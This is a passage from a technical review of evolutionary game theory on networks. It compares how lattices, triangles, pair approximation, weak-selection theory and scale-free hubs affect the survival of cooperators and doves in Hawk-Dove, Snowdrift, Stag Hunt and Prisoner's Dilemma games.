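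When runs started with 50% cooperators, the final share of cooperators was practically the same on every network as in a mixed population. In the Snowdrift square, only the positions of the steps in the staircase differed slightly. The result also held when players updated one at a time, when each player reconsidered its strategy in 1% of time steps instead of 10%, and when runs were up to ten times longer.

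A possible reason is that players using best response don't copy neighbours with high payoffs. For example, a pair of doves on a lattice would not copy a hawk that earns more by being next to both.

Lattices did make a difference in the Stag Hunt when the starting share of cooperators wasn't 50%. Starting from one third cooperators, a well-mixed population reaches full cooperation in a quarter of the square, but on the lattices cooperators won in about twice that area. This also happened on the lattice with 4 neighbours, which has no triangles, so the effect doesn't require them.

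The researchers attribute this to the shape of the borders. At S = −0.6 and T = 0.2 on the 8-neighbour lattice, a straight border doesn't move, because a defector there has three cooperating neighbours and would gain nothing by switching. Where the border has a step, the defector in the corner has four cooperating neighbours and earns 0.8 in total, but would earn 1.6 by cooperating. It switches, which moves the step along the border, and the group of cooperators grows.

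Because of these findings, they questioned how far imitation models apply to economic behaviour. If people choose the best reply to what their neighbours are doing, the network may matter much less than it does in imitation models.

### High clustering in separate cliques

A high clustering coefficient doesn't always have the effects seen on lattices. Roca and colleagues cite work on networks made of cliques, small groups whose members are all linked to each other, with only a few links between groups. These networks are highly clustered, but games on them turn out much as they do on the 4-neighbour lattice, which has no clustering (Γ = 0).

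If players form cliques of four and each has one link to a player elsewhere, each player has four neighbours. Three of the six pairs of neighbours are linked, so Γ is 0.5, higher than on the 8-neighbour lattice. But triangles in different cliques share no links. When cooperators fill a clique, each outside player linked to it is usually linked to only one of them.

On the 8-neighbour lattice, triangles that share links form a chain across the whole network, so a growing group of cooperators can reach players who already have several cooperating neighbours. Later work attributed the difference between the two kinds of network to these overlapping triangles. Roca and colleagues accordingly limit their claim about clustering to networks with the same local pattern everywhere, such as lattices.

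Separate cliques hold back cooperators, but it isn't clear that they would also spare doves. The overlap matters for groups that need to spread, while doves at high r die out alone or in pairs. For a pair of doves in one of these four-player cliques, the earlier calculation gives a threshold of r = 1/2, above which the pair is more likely to lose a member than to gain one. The threshold is 3/4 for players with four neighbours and no triangles. Triangles inside a clique can therefore harm a pair of doves even if they don't connect to other triangles.

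### What the comparison means for network reciprocity

Roca and colleagues conclude that the Stag Hunt is a better example of network reciprocity than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Nowak and May's result had made the standard one. Among the imitation rules they tested, only unconditional imitation gave cooperators a significant advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, lattices with triangles helped cooperators under every rule.

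*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* adds that "promotion of cooperation" is ambiguous unless researchers say which games they mean. On the 8-neighbour lattice with the replicator rule, cooperation falls along most of the Hawk-Dove diagonal and on average across the Snowdrift square, but rises strongly in the Stag Hunt. A researcher who studied only one of these games could conclude that the lattice helps or harms cooperation, depending on the game.

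Roca and colleagues doubt that general laws about cooperation on spatial networks are possible. They recommend modelling each practical problem with its own game, network and way of changing strategy.

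## The shapes of dove groups on a lattice, measured in 2010

The local-density explanation assumes that doves gather, so that a player near them has a higher share of dove neighbours than the population average. In 2010, Fu and colleagues counted the neighbours of doves on the 8-neighbour lattice, using the replicator rule with one random neighbour and asynchronous updating. They simulated both the Snowdrift form of the Hawk-Dove game and the Prisoner's Dilemma to compare the groups that form in each.

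### Small blocks among hawks

Each run started with a square block of cooperators (3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 15 by 15) in the middle of a 125 by 125 lattice of defectors. Fu and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and counted the cooperators as survivors if they reached the edge of the lattice.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, and u is the cost divided by the benefit. After rescaling, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn u each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 1 + u and the cooperator earns nothing.

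Larger blocks survived more often in this game, and every block died out when u was above about 0.15. Near that limit, the surviving groups had about 60 members. Larger blocks may do better because they have longer sides but still only four corners, where cooperators earn the least. A cooperator on a straight side earns 5 in total and a defector facing it earns 3 + 8u, so the cooperator does better when u is below 1/4. A cooperator at a corner earns only 3, less than that defector at any u above zero.

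In the Snowdrift game, the size of the block made no difference. Doves survived when r was below about 0.78 and died out above it, which matches the threshold of 7/9 for a lone dove. Below this threshold, doves can persist even if the block breaks up completely, because single doves survive and spread.

The lone-dove threshold is less accurate on the 4-neighbour lattice. In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert used the same rule on a 100 by 100 lattice. Doves survived up to an r of about 0.68, although a lone dove earns less than its neighbours once r is above 0.6. Hauert attributes the difference to larger groups of doves.

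The thresholds for two linked doves support this. On the 4-neighbour lattice, a pair can outlast a lone dove, up to r = 0.75, but on the 8-neighbour lattice the thresholds for a pair and a lone dove are almost the same.

### How the groups change with r

After a short adjustment around the original block, the doves spread outwards at a steady speed, so their number grew in proportion to the square of time. The mix of doves and hawks behind the advancing front hardly changed. Fu and colleagues could therefore study the groups after the doves had spread across the whole lattice, averaging over 100 runs that started from 15 by 15 blocks.

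| Range of r | Share of doves | Groups of doves |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Close to 100% | One connected group |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | Below 1 − r | One connected group with specks of hawks inside |
| 0.35 to 0.68 | Below 1 − r, often by more than 0.1 | Many small, branching groups |
| 0.68 to 0.78 | Falls more steeply | Mostly single doves and pairs by r = 0.7 |
| Above 0.78 | None | None |

Cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma also split into separate groups as conditions worsened, but their groups were compact. The Snowdrift game could produce more than ten times as many groups.

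### The shape measure

To put a number on these differences, Fu and colleagues counted two kinds of links for each group: the links between its members (I) and the links from members to hawks outside (O). Their shape measure is

g = (2I − O)/(2I + O)

The measure runs from −1 for a lone dove to 1 for a group with no hawk neighbours. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each link inside the group counts once for each of the two doves it joins. The values below follow from the formula on the 8-neighbour lattice.

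| Group | Links inside | Links to hawks | Shape measure g | Doves among a member's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dove | 0 | 8 | −1 | 0% |
| Two doves | 1 | 14 | −0.75 | 13% |
| Straight row of nine | 8 | 56 | −0.56 | 22% |
| 3 by 3 block | 20 | 32 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 8 by 8 block | 210 | 92 | 0.64 | 82% |

The measure depends on size as well as shape. A 3 by 3 block is as compact as nine doves can be, but it scores far lower than an 8 by 8 block because a larger share of its members are on the edge.

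Fu and colleagues averaged g over all groups, giving larger groups more weight. Since every player has eight neighbours, this average equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of doves among all the neighbours of doves. The average therefore gives the neighbour count needed to test the local-density explanation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, g stayed above 0.5 wherever cooperators survived, so at least three quarters of a cooperator's neighbours were cooperators. In the Snowdrift game, g fell from nearly 1 at low r to zero near r = 0.32, and was negative at higher r.

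Fu and colleagues suggest using these patterns to tell the two games apart in real populations, such as microbes, where payoffs are hard to measure. Compact patches would point to a Prisoner's Dilemma and thin, branching ones to a Snowdrift (Hawk-Dove) game. They found similar results with the Fermi rule in place of the replicator rule. But under unconditional imitation, doves in the Hawk-Dove game can advance along straight borders, so a compact patch might also reflect how the organisms change strategy.

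### Doves around a dove and in the whole population

Fu and colleagues describe negative values of g as negative assortment, meaning that doves meet hawks more often than they meet other doves. This is accurate as a count of meetings, but scattering doves at random can also make g negative. g is zero when half of a dove's neighbours are doves. Under random scattering, the share of doves among a dove's neighbours would equal their share of the population, so if a fraction 1 − r of the population were doves, g would be 1 − 2r. At r = 0.8, for example, g would be −0.6 even if doves did not avoid one another.

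In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators grouped together much more than they would by chance. When u was between 0.1 and 0.15, they were a minority of the population but made up at least three quarters of a cooperator's neighbours.

For the Snowdrift game at r = 0.32, the share of doves in the population can be estimated from q. Under the replicator rule, this share stops changing when linked doves and hawks earn the same on average, counting each dove-hawk link once.

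In each of these links, one of the dove's eight neighbours is the hawk, and one of the hawk's is the dove. Suppose doves make up a share a of the dove's seven other neighbours and a share b of the hawk's. Their total payoffs are equal when

8(1 − r) + 7ar = (1 + r)(1 + 7b)

If these other neighbours are typical for a dove and a hawk, a is the measured 50% and the equation gives b as about 57%. The number of links from doves to hawks must equal the number from hawks to doves, so the population share is then about 53%.

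| At r = 0.32 | Share of doves |
|---|---|
| Among a dove's neighbours (measured) | 50% |
| Among a hawk's neighbours (estimated) | 57% |
| In the whole population (estimated) | 53% |
| In a mixed population | 68% |

The estimated shortfall of 15 percentage points fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the share was often more than 0.1 below 1 − r.

These figures don't fit the local-density explanation as Roca and colleagues first stated it. They assumed that the local share of doves is higher than the population share and settles at 1 − r, which is 68% at r = 0.32. At that value of r, however, doves appear to have slightly fewer dove neighbours than the average player, and the local share is well below 68% around both doves and hawks.

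The explanation works better if it is limited to places where doves and hawks meet, but the balance point there is lower than 1 − r. If a linked dove and hawk have the same share of doves among their other neighbours, so that a = b, the equation gives a = 1 − 9r/7. At a local share of 1 − r, the dove earns less than the hawk because one of the dove's neighbours must be a hawk, while one of the hawk's must be a dove. This lowers the balance point by 2r/7, or about 0.09 at r = 0.32 and 0.14 at r = 0.5, even if doves do not cluster.

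Grouping together in itself helps doves, but by the same calculation they make up more than 1 − r of the population only if the share of doves among doves' neighbours is more than 2r/7 higher than among hawks' neighbours. This happens at very low r, where the remaining hawks are mostly in pairs. About 7/8 of a paired hawk's neighbours are doves, compared with nearly all of a dove's. At r = 0.32, the share would need to be about 9 percentage points higher among doves' neighbours, but it is an estimated 7 points lower.

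Triangles matter because they make a and b more alike. A linked dove and hawk on the 8-neighbour lattice share three of their seven other neighbours on average, so they benefit from many of the same doves. If a and b were always equal, doves would disappear at r = 7/9, close to the value at which they disappeared in the simulations.

### Pair approximation step by step

Fu and colleagues also compared their simulations with pair approximation, which replaces the lattice with two equations. For the Snowdrift game with eight neighbours, it works as follows.

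1. Describe the population by two numbers: the share of doves, x, and the share of doves among a dove's neighbours, q. The share among a hawk's neighbours then follows from the number of links between doves and hawks.
2. Choose a hawk to update. Treat each of its eight neighbours as a separate random draw, which gives the probability of every possible number of dove neighbours and the hawk's payoff in each case.
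3. Choose one of its neighbours for comparison. If this neighbour is a dove, its payoff depends on its seven other neighbours. Assume that each of them is a dove with probability q, as for any dove, even though this dove is known to be next to a hawk.
4. Multiply the probability of each combination by the chance that the hawk copies the dove, and add up the results. This gives the rate at which hawks become doves. Repeat the calculation for doves that become hawks.
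5. Work out how these changes affect the number of links between doves. A hawk with three dove neighbours, for instance, creates three such links when it becomes a dove. This gives the rate of change of q.
6. Follow x and q until both stop changing.

The assumption in step 3 is called a closure. *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2012) explains that the exact equations for pairs depend on the frequencies of groups of three, which pair frequencies alone don't determine. Different closures give different versions of pair approximation.

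The standard closure ignores triangles because it treats the dove's other neighbours as independent of the hawk's, although some of them may be the same players. The only network information it uses is the number of neighbours, so it gives the same answer for a lattice and a random network with equal degrees, as Hauert and Szabó (2005) point out in *Game theory and physics*.

Pair approximation can produce large errors. In Hauert and Szabó's Prisoner's Dilemma with 4 neighbours, it predicted that cooperators would survive until the cost reached 0.290 of the net benefit, but in simulations on the lattice they died out at 0.021. Hauert and Szabó attribute this difference to small groups of cooperators, which pair approximation can't describe properly.

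Pair approximation did better in Fu and colleagues' Snowdrift game, where it predicted g well over most of the range. They explain that thin groups contain fewer closed loops than compact ones, so ignoring loops causes less error. But the approximation predicted no extinction threshold, while the simulated doves died out near 0.78.

The payoffs of rare doves suggest why. In the calculation, a hawk next to a rare dove almost never has a second dove neighbour, so it earns 1 + r in total. A dove with two dove neighbours earns 8 − 6r, which is more than the hawk earns whenever r is below 1. Doves in small chains can therefore keep spreading even when r is close to 1. On the lattice, hawks with several dove neighbours prevent this.

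### Adding triangles to the calculation

*Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* (Morita, 2008) adds the clustering coefficient to step 3. When a dove and a hawk are linked, a fraction Γ of the dove's other neighbours are also neighbours of the hawk. Each neighbour in the remaining fraction, 1 − Γ, is a dove with probability q, as before.

For the shared neighbours, Morita used the Kirkwood approximation, which estimates the frequency of a triangle from the frequencies of its three pairs. If h is the share of hawks among a hawk's neighbours, a shared neighbour is a dove or a hawk in the ratio q to h. The probability that one of the dove's other neighbours is a dove then becomes

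(1 − Γ)q + Γ × q/(q + h)

Under one update rule, players with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen to reproduce, and their offspring replace a random neighbour. Morita found that the correction then has the same effect as reducing the number of neighbours from k to k − Γ(k − 1). This subtracts the average number of neighbours that two linked players share, which is 3 on the 8-neighbour lattice, leaving 5. Simulations on networks where each player has 4 neighbours agreed well with the formula, except at high clustering, where Morita suspected that longer loops had an effect.

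An earlier correction comes from van Baalen (2000), in *Pair Approximations for Different Spatial Geometries*. In the form that Fu and colleagues give, it multiplies q by

(1 − Γ) + Γ × (frequency of dove-hawk links ÷ frequency expected by chance)

If doves and hawks are linked less often than expected by chance, the correction lowers the probability that a dove next to a hawk has other dove neighbours. Van Baalen's version calculates one probability with the Kirkwood formula and subtracts it from one to get the other. Morita's version calculates both with the formula, then rescales them to add up to one.

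Fu and colleagues tried these corrections and found that they improved the predictions only marginally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corrected calculation underestimated both the frequency of cooperators and their extinction threshold. In the Snowdrift game, it still overestimated the threshold.

For the Snowdrift game, though, the change is qualitative, because the standard version had no threshold. Morita's correction gives a hawk beside a rare dove an average of 3q/(1 + q) additional dove neighbours on the 8-neighbour lattice. These shared neighbours make small groups of doves vulnerable. At r = 0.32, the correction raises the estimated population share of doves only slightly, from about 53% to 54%.

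### Later approximations

Rogers (2011), in *Maximum-entropy moment-closure for stochastic systems on networks*, found that the Kirkwood formula, the usual way of handling triangles, gives probabilities that generally don't add up to one and that don't match the pair frequencies used to calculate them. Rogers proposed a replacement that assumes as little as possible beyond those frequencies.

The test case was an epidemic on a small-world network of 1,000 people, many of whose contacts formed triangles. The new formula predicted the states of people in triangles much more accurately than the Kirkwood formula, but predicted the course of the epidemic less accurately. The standard closure for three people in a row had overestimated the number still open to infection, and the Kirkwood formula had underestimated it in triangles, so the two errors had largely cancelled out. A small improvement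 in overall fit, like the one Fu and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that a correction describes triangles correctly.

On a 4-neighbour lattice, Rogers's calculation tracked each person together with all four neighbours and was considerably more accurate than pair approximation. It required 243 equations, each with about 1.6 million terms. The same method for two strategies and eight neighbours would start with 512 equations, one for each arrangement of a player and its neighbours.

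*High-Accuracy Approximation of Evolutionary Pairwise Games on Complex Networks* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2023) develops equations that model games more accurately than standard pair approximation, but it focuses mainly on average degree and unequal degrees. *Data-Driven Optimal Closures for Mean-Cluster Models* (2022) describes each regular lattice by its number of neighbours and its proportion of triangles, which leaves out longer loops.

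## What has been proved for weak selection since 2006

Weak selection is the limit in which payoffs barely affect who copies whom, and it makes calculations for games on networks much simpler. Theorists usually write a player's fitness, which determines its chance of being copied, as 1 − w + w × payoff, so fitness equals payoff when w = 1. When w is close to 0, players copy one another almost at random, and a small average advantage determines which strategy spreads in the long run.

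### A mixed population with altered payoffs

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, studied large random networks where every player has k neighbours. They found that under weak selection, the strategies' shares change as they would in a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game, in which R and P stay the same, S rises by a correction Δ, and T falls by Δ.

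In the Hawk-Dove game, a mixed population settles at a dove share of S/(S + T − 1). The correction leaves S + T unchanged at 2, so the new share is 1 − r + Δ.

The correction depends on the update rule:

- Pairwise comparison is the Fermi rule with a small β, so a player copies a random neighbour about half the time.
- Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty position, with chances proportional to fitness.
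- Imitation updating is proportional updating with fitness in place of payoffs.

| Rule | Correction Δ | Δ for Hawk-Dove, k = 8 | Doves at r = 0.3 | Doves at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed population | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise comparison | (R − P + S − T)/(k − 2) | (1 − 2r)/6 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | (9 − 2r)/54 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | (11 − 6r)/66 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

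Under pairwise comparison, the network raises the share of doves when r is below 1/2 and lowers it when r is above 1/2. Under the other two rules, it raises the share at every r. The correction is smaller when players have more neighbours. With 4 neighbours instead of 8, pairwise comparison would give 0.90 and 0.10.

Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered birth-death updating, in which a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The correction is the same as for pairwise comparison. They note that the loss of doves at high r agrees qualitatively with Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, but they do not compare the results numerically because those simulations did not use weak selection.

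Roca and colleagues give the same three expressions in their 2009 review, but swap the labels for death-birth and imitation. The labels can be checked against the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator loses c and the other player gains b. The expression with (k + 1)(k − 2) implies that cooperators win when b/c is above k, and the one with (k + 3)(k − 2) implies that they win when b/c is above k + 2. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived the first condition for death-birth updating and the second for imitation in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006). *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* also gives the expression with (k + 1)(k − 2) for death-birth. For the Hawk-Dove game with 8 neighbours, the swap changes the share of doves by at most about 0.05.

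### Where the correction comes from

Ohtsuki and Nowak used pair approximation, which is easier to solve under weak selection because nearly random copying quickly settles which strategies are next to each other, while the overall share of doves, x, changes slowly. They could therefore calculate the local arrangement first, as if payoffs had no effect.

Copying creates neighbours with the same strategy, so doves have more dove neighbours than hawks do. The share of doves is [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1) among a dove's neighbours and (k − 2)x/(k − 1) among a hawk's. The difference is 1/(k − 1) for every value of r. With 8 neighbours and half the population doves, the two shares are 57% and 43%.

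Under pairwise comparison, the share of doves stops changing when linked doves and hawks earn the same on average. Inserting these local shares into their payoffs gives

x = (k − 1 − kr)/(k − 2)

which is the same as 1 − r + Δ. Two effects compete here. A dove has on average one more dove than a hawk among its k − 1 other neighbours, which helps it. But in a linked pair of a dove and a hawk, the dove has to play a hawk and the hawk gets to play a dove. The two effects cancel at r = 1/2.

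With 8 neighbours, the formula gives only doves when r is below 1/8 and only hawks when r is above 7/8. These are also the thresholds for a pair of hawks and a pair of doves on a network without triangles. When doves are rare, a dove next to a hawk has on average one dove neighbour, and the hawk has no dove neighbour except that one, as in the calculation for an isolated pair.

Under death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the player that died. On a network without triangles, they are not linked to each other, so a hawk loses the advantage of playing against its competitor. In the formula, R − P, which helps doves, therefore has k + 1 times the weight of S − T, which harms them. Under pairwise comparison, the two have equal weight.

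Doves then survive at every r and take over completely when r is below 9/56, or about 0.16. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* uses the same equation to find when a population with a single strategy can resist a few invaders. A population of doves can do so when r is below the same threshold, 9/56. Under imitation updating, doves take over when r is below 11/72, or about 0.15.

### One number for the structure of a population

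Pair approximation ignores triangles, so these formulas can't show whether clustering matters under weak selection. More exact methods can, at least when the question is which strategy does better overall.

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, showed that for a wide range of populations with occasional mutations, weak selection favours cooperators over defectors when

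σR + S > T + σP

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In this result, "favours" means that cooperators make up more than half the population, averaged over a long time. When mutations are very rare, it also means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

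For the Hawk-Dove game, the condition simplifies to r < σ/2. In a large mixed population, σ is 1, so selection favours doves when r is below 1/2. Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula for death-birth updating implies that σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) in a large population. With k = 8 neighbours, σ is 9/7, and selection favours doves when r is below 9/14, or about 0.64. Their results give a threshold of 11/18, or about 0.61, for imitation and 1/2 for birth-death updating, the same as in a mixed population.

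These are the same values of r at which the share of doves in Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas falls to one half. The structure coefficient therefore shows when doves are in the majority, but not how large their share is at other values of r.

### Why triangles drop out

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived exact conditions for cooperation on networks that look the same from every position, such as square lattices with opposite edges joined. They used inclusive fitness, a method that counts an individual's effects on others who carry the same gene. Under death-birth updating, the condition depends only on the number of players and the number of neighbours each has.

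*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2017) extended the exact solution to any network. Its method, based on coalescence times, also shows why triangles don't matter on a network where every player has k neighbours.

1. Trace two players' strategies back through the players they were copied from. Each line of copying is a random walk on the network, and the coalescence time is the average time until the two walks meet. The shorter it is, the more likely the two players are to have the same strategy.
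2. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times for players at the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps. A walk can turn back, so a two-step walk may end where it started.
3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with benefit b and cost c, death-birth updating favours cooperators when b(t₃ − t₁) > c × t₂. Competitors for an empty position are two steps apart. A player's own neighbours are one step away, and its competitor's neighbours are three steps away. Cooperators gain if their own neighbours are more likely than their competitors' neighbours to share their strategy.
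4. With N players who each have k neighbours, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, if each step by either walk takes one unit of time. The term N/k arises because a two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/k.
5. Cooperators therefore need b/c to be above k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which approaches k in a large population. The corresponding structure coefficient is σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N].

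Triangles determine how often a random walk returns to its start after three steps. That probability first affects t₄, which the condition doesn't include. The 8-neighbour lattice, with a clustering coefficient of 3/7, therefore has exactly the same threshold as a random network of the same size where every player has 8 neighbours. With 2,500 players, selection favours doves on both networks when r is below 0.642.

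Under pairwise comparison, the competitors are directly linked, so the condition becomes b(t₂ − t₁) > c × t₁. Since t₂ is always one less than t₁, this never holds when b and c are positive. The structure coefficient is (N − 2)/N, the same as in a mixed population. Doves are therefore in the majority only when r is below about 1/2, regardless of the number of neighbours or triangles. A similar calculation shows that the number of triangles also has no effect under imitation updating.

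Ohtsuki and colleagues expected pair approximation to be less accurate on networks with loops. Some of their simulations used a population of 100. At that size, with 8 neighbours, the exact threshold for b/c under death-birth updating is 9.3, whereas pair approximation predicts 8. But this difference comes entirely from the small population, and it is the same on a lattice and a random network.

### What triangles might still affect

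The exact result leaves open whether triangles affect the share of doves when that share is not one half. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under death-birth updating for a single cooperator to be more likely to take over than if payoffs had no effect. For a general game, the condition also includes the time until three random walks meet, multiplied by S + T − R − P. That sum is zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed benefit and cost, but 1 in the Hawk-Dove game.

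Pair approximation gives an estimate of this second threshold on a random network. The formula in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives r = 0.80 for 8 neighbours, compared with 2/3 in a large mixed population. The share of doves at the threshold is one third in both cases. Triangles could change this value on a lattice, because they may change how soon three walks meet.

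Some evidence suggests that loops matter under weak selection in games with more than two players. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, used pair approximation to study such games with death-birth updating. Their simulations agreed with the approximation on random networks with equal degrees, but differed systematically from it on lattices and other networks with many loops. The effect may be smaller in the Hawk-Dove game, which has only two players.

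### Strong ties, communities and changing games

Allen and colleagues tested many networks and found that cooperation does best in societies based on strong ties between pairs. Judging by the coalescence times, this is probably because cooperators benefit when a two-step walk is likely to return to its start, which happens more often when each player has one especially close partner.

Suppose every player has 8 neighbours, but one mutual partner accounts for half of its interactions and copying, and the other seven share the rest equally. This adds no triangles to the network, but it raises the probability that a two-step random walk returns to its starting point from 0.125 to 0.29. In a large population under death-birth updating, the effect is equivalent to having 3.5 neighbours, so selection favours doves when r is below 0.9 instead of 0.64.

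*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) extends Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation to networks made of communities with few links between them. Everyone in a community has the same number of neighbours, but that number differs between communities. Cassese averages the correction over the communities, weighting each by its size.

If half the players have 4 neighbours and half have 8, death-birth updating gives a dove share of 0.55 at r = 0.7, compared with 0.50 if everyone has 6. Under pairwise comparison, the share is 0.17, compared with 0.20. In the Hawk-Dove game, if both strategies would survive in each community on its own, averaging the correction gives the same result as averaging the dove shares of completely separate communities, so the links between communities have no effect of their own.

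The thresholds in Cassese's paper show that death-birth updating helps doves more than imitation updating does, although Cassese concludes the opposite. With 8 neighbours, doves take over when r is below 0.161 under death-birth updating and below 0.153 under imitation.

The two papers from 2026 allow the game to change over time. In Pi and colleagues' model, linked players switch between games for outside reasons, such as the seasons. Under death-birth updating, whether selection favours cooperators depends only on the average payoffs. For example, if players with 8 neighbours spend half their time at r = 0.4 and half at r = 0.8, the average r is 0.6. This is below the threshold of 9/14, so selection favours doves, although it would favour hawks if r were always 0.8.

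Zhang and colleagues also let the next game depend on what the two players did. Moving to a more valuable game after mutual cooperation helped cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Snowdrift game. In a population of 100 where everyone is linked to everyone else, selection never favours cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, however large the benefit. If the two games are mixed at random and more than about 1.5% are Snowdrift games, selection favours cooperators when the benefit is large enough.

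### Why strong selection gives different results

Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation for many games under stronger selection. Roca and colleagues disagree, and point out that the weak-selection correction depends on S and T only through S − T. A Stag Hunt and a Hawk-Dove game with the same difference therefore get the same correction, but networks often affect the two games in opposite ways under strong selection.

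In their Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, for example, Δ is −0.05 under pairwise comparison with 8 neighbours, so the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread rises from 65% to 70%. Yet under the replicator rule on the 8-neighbour lattice, cooperators took over from a start of 50%. The formula leaves out triangles, which may explain part of this difference. The lattice's effects on the two games became more alike as Roca and colleagues reduced β in the Fermi rule, so the strength of selection also matters.

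With 8 neighbours and r = 0.32, weak selection would give 74% doves in the Hawk-Dove game, compared with an estimated 53% in Fu and colleagues' lattice simulations. The difference comes from how doves and hawks are arranged, because the condition for a stable share is the same under the replicator rule and weak pairwise comparison. Weak selection makes the share of doves among a dove's neighbours 14 percentage points higher than among a hawk's. In the simulations, it was an estimated 7 points lower than among a hawk's, based on Fu and colleagues' measurements.

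Under weak selection, a player often copies a neighbour that earns less, so groups of doves form and break up almost at random. Under the replicator rule, a player copies only neighbours that earn more. A hawk surrounded by doves is then copied often, while a dove surrounded by hawks survives if r is low enough, and both processes break up groups of doves. Triangles probably explain little of the gap at r = 0.32, since pair approximation, which ignores them, came close to the measured arrangement over most of the range.

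The replicator rule also has no weak-selection limit of this kind. Making all payoffs smaller can slow copying but never makes it random. The proof that triangles don't affect which strategy is in the majority therefore doesn't apply to the replicator rule.

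## Uneven, real and changing networks, from 2005 to 2026

In many social and technological networks, the number of neighbours varies far more than on a lattice or a random graph. Scale-free networks are an extreme case, with a few very well-connected players called hubs. The usual way to build one is to add players one at a time and link each newcomer to existing players, favouring those with many neighbours. If each newcomer makes three links, players have six neighbours on average, but about 40% have only three and about one in a thousand has a hundred or more.

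Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the Hawk-Dove game on such networks in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005). Doves did much better there than on the networks studied before. In *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (2009), Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi attributed this to doves occupying the hubs. Santos, Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts (2006) found that more unequal degrees favoured cooperation in every dilemma they studied. Large scale-free networks of the usual kind have almost no triangles, so clustering can't explain these gains.

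### Why doves keep the hubs

Suppose r = 0.5, a hub has 50 neighbours, and each of them has four neighbours, including the hub. Players add up their payoffs from the Snowdrift form of the game.

| The hub's neighbours | Total for a dove hub | Total for a hawk hub |
|---|---|---|
| All doves | 50 | 75 |
| Half doves | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| All hawks | 25 | 0 |

An ordinary player can earn at most 4 × 1.5 = 6, so at first the neighbours tend to copy the hub. Once a hawk hub has only two dove neighbours left, it earns 3, while one of those doves earns 3.5 if its other three neighbours are also doves. The hub may then copy that dove. As a dove, the hub earns at least 25, even if every neighbour is a hawk, so no ordinary neighbour can earn enough to make it switch back.

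This last step depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gains nothing from a defector, so a cooperating hub is safe only while enough of its neighbours cooperate. In the Hawk-Dove game, a dove hub surrounded by hawks earns more than any neighbour if it has more than (1 + r)/(1 − r) times as many links as that neighbour. The required ratio is 3 at r = 0.5, 9 at r = 0.8 and 19 at r = 0.9, so at high r only the largest hubs meet this requirement. A hawk in another hub can still earn more than the dove hub, at least until the hawk's own neighbours have become hawks.

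Hubs can therefore make a strategy more successful as it becomes more common, as happens in the Stag Hunt. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found a similar change in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On networks where every player had the same number of neighbours, the population as a whole behaved as if the two strategies could coexist, while on uneven networks it behaved as if it were playing a coordination game.

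However, *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* found high cooperation in its model on scale-free networks even when the hubs were hawks. This would make sense if players respond to their neighbours instead of copying them, because a hawk hub gives each of its neighbours a reason to play dove.

### Adding payoffs or averaging them

If the players in this example average their payoffs instead, a dove hub with 50 dove neighbours earns 1 per game, while an ordinary hawk with four dove neighbours earns 1.5. The hub can then copy the hawk, whereas with total payoffs the hub would have 50 and the hawk only 6.

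*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) examines the effect of shifting payoffs from totals towards averages. Cooperators still reached the hubs but often lost them again to defectors. With fully normalised payoffs, the players with the fewest links drove the evolution.

The size of the effect also depends on how many neighbours players have. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) reports that as the average number of neighbours rose, cooperation fell when payoffs were totalled and rose when they were averaged, so the difference in cooperation between the two methods narrowed.

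Neither total nor average payoffs suit every population. Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007), in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, prefer a form of total payoff because it reflects differences in how many contacts people have. They say averages could suit people who see each contact less often as their number of contacts grows, or who use up resources maintaining each relationship.

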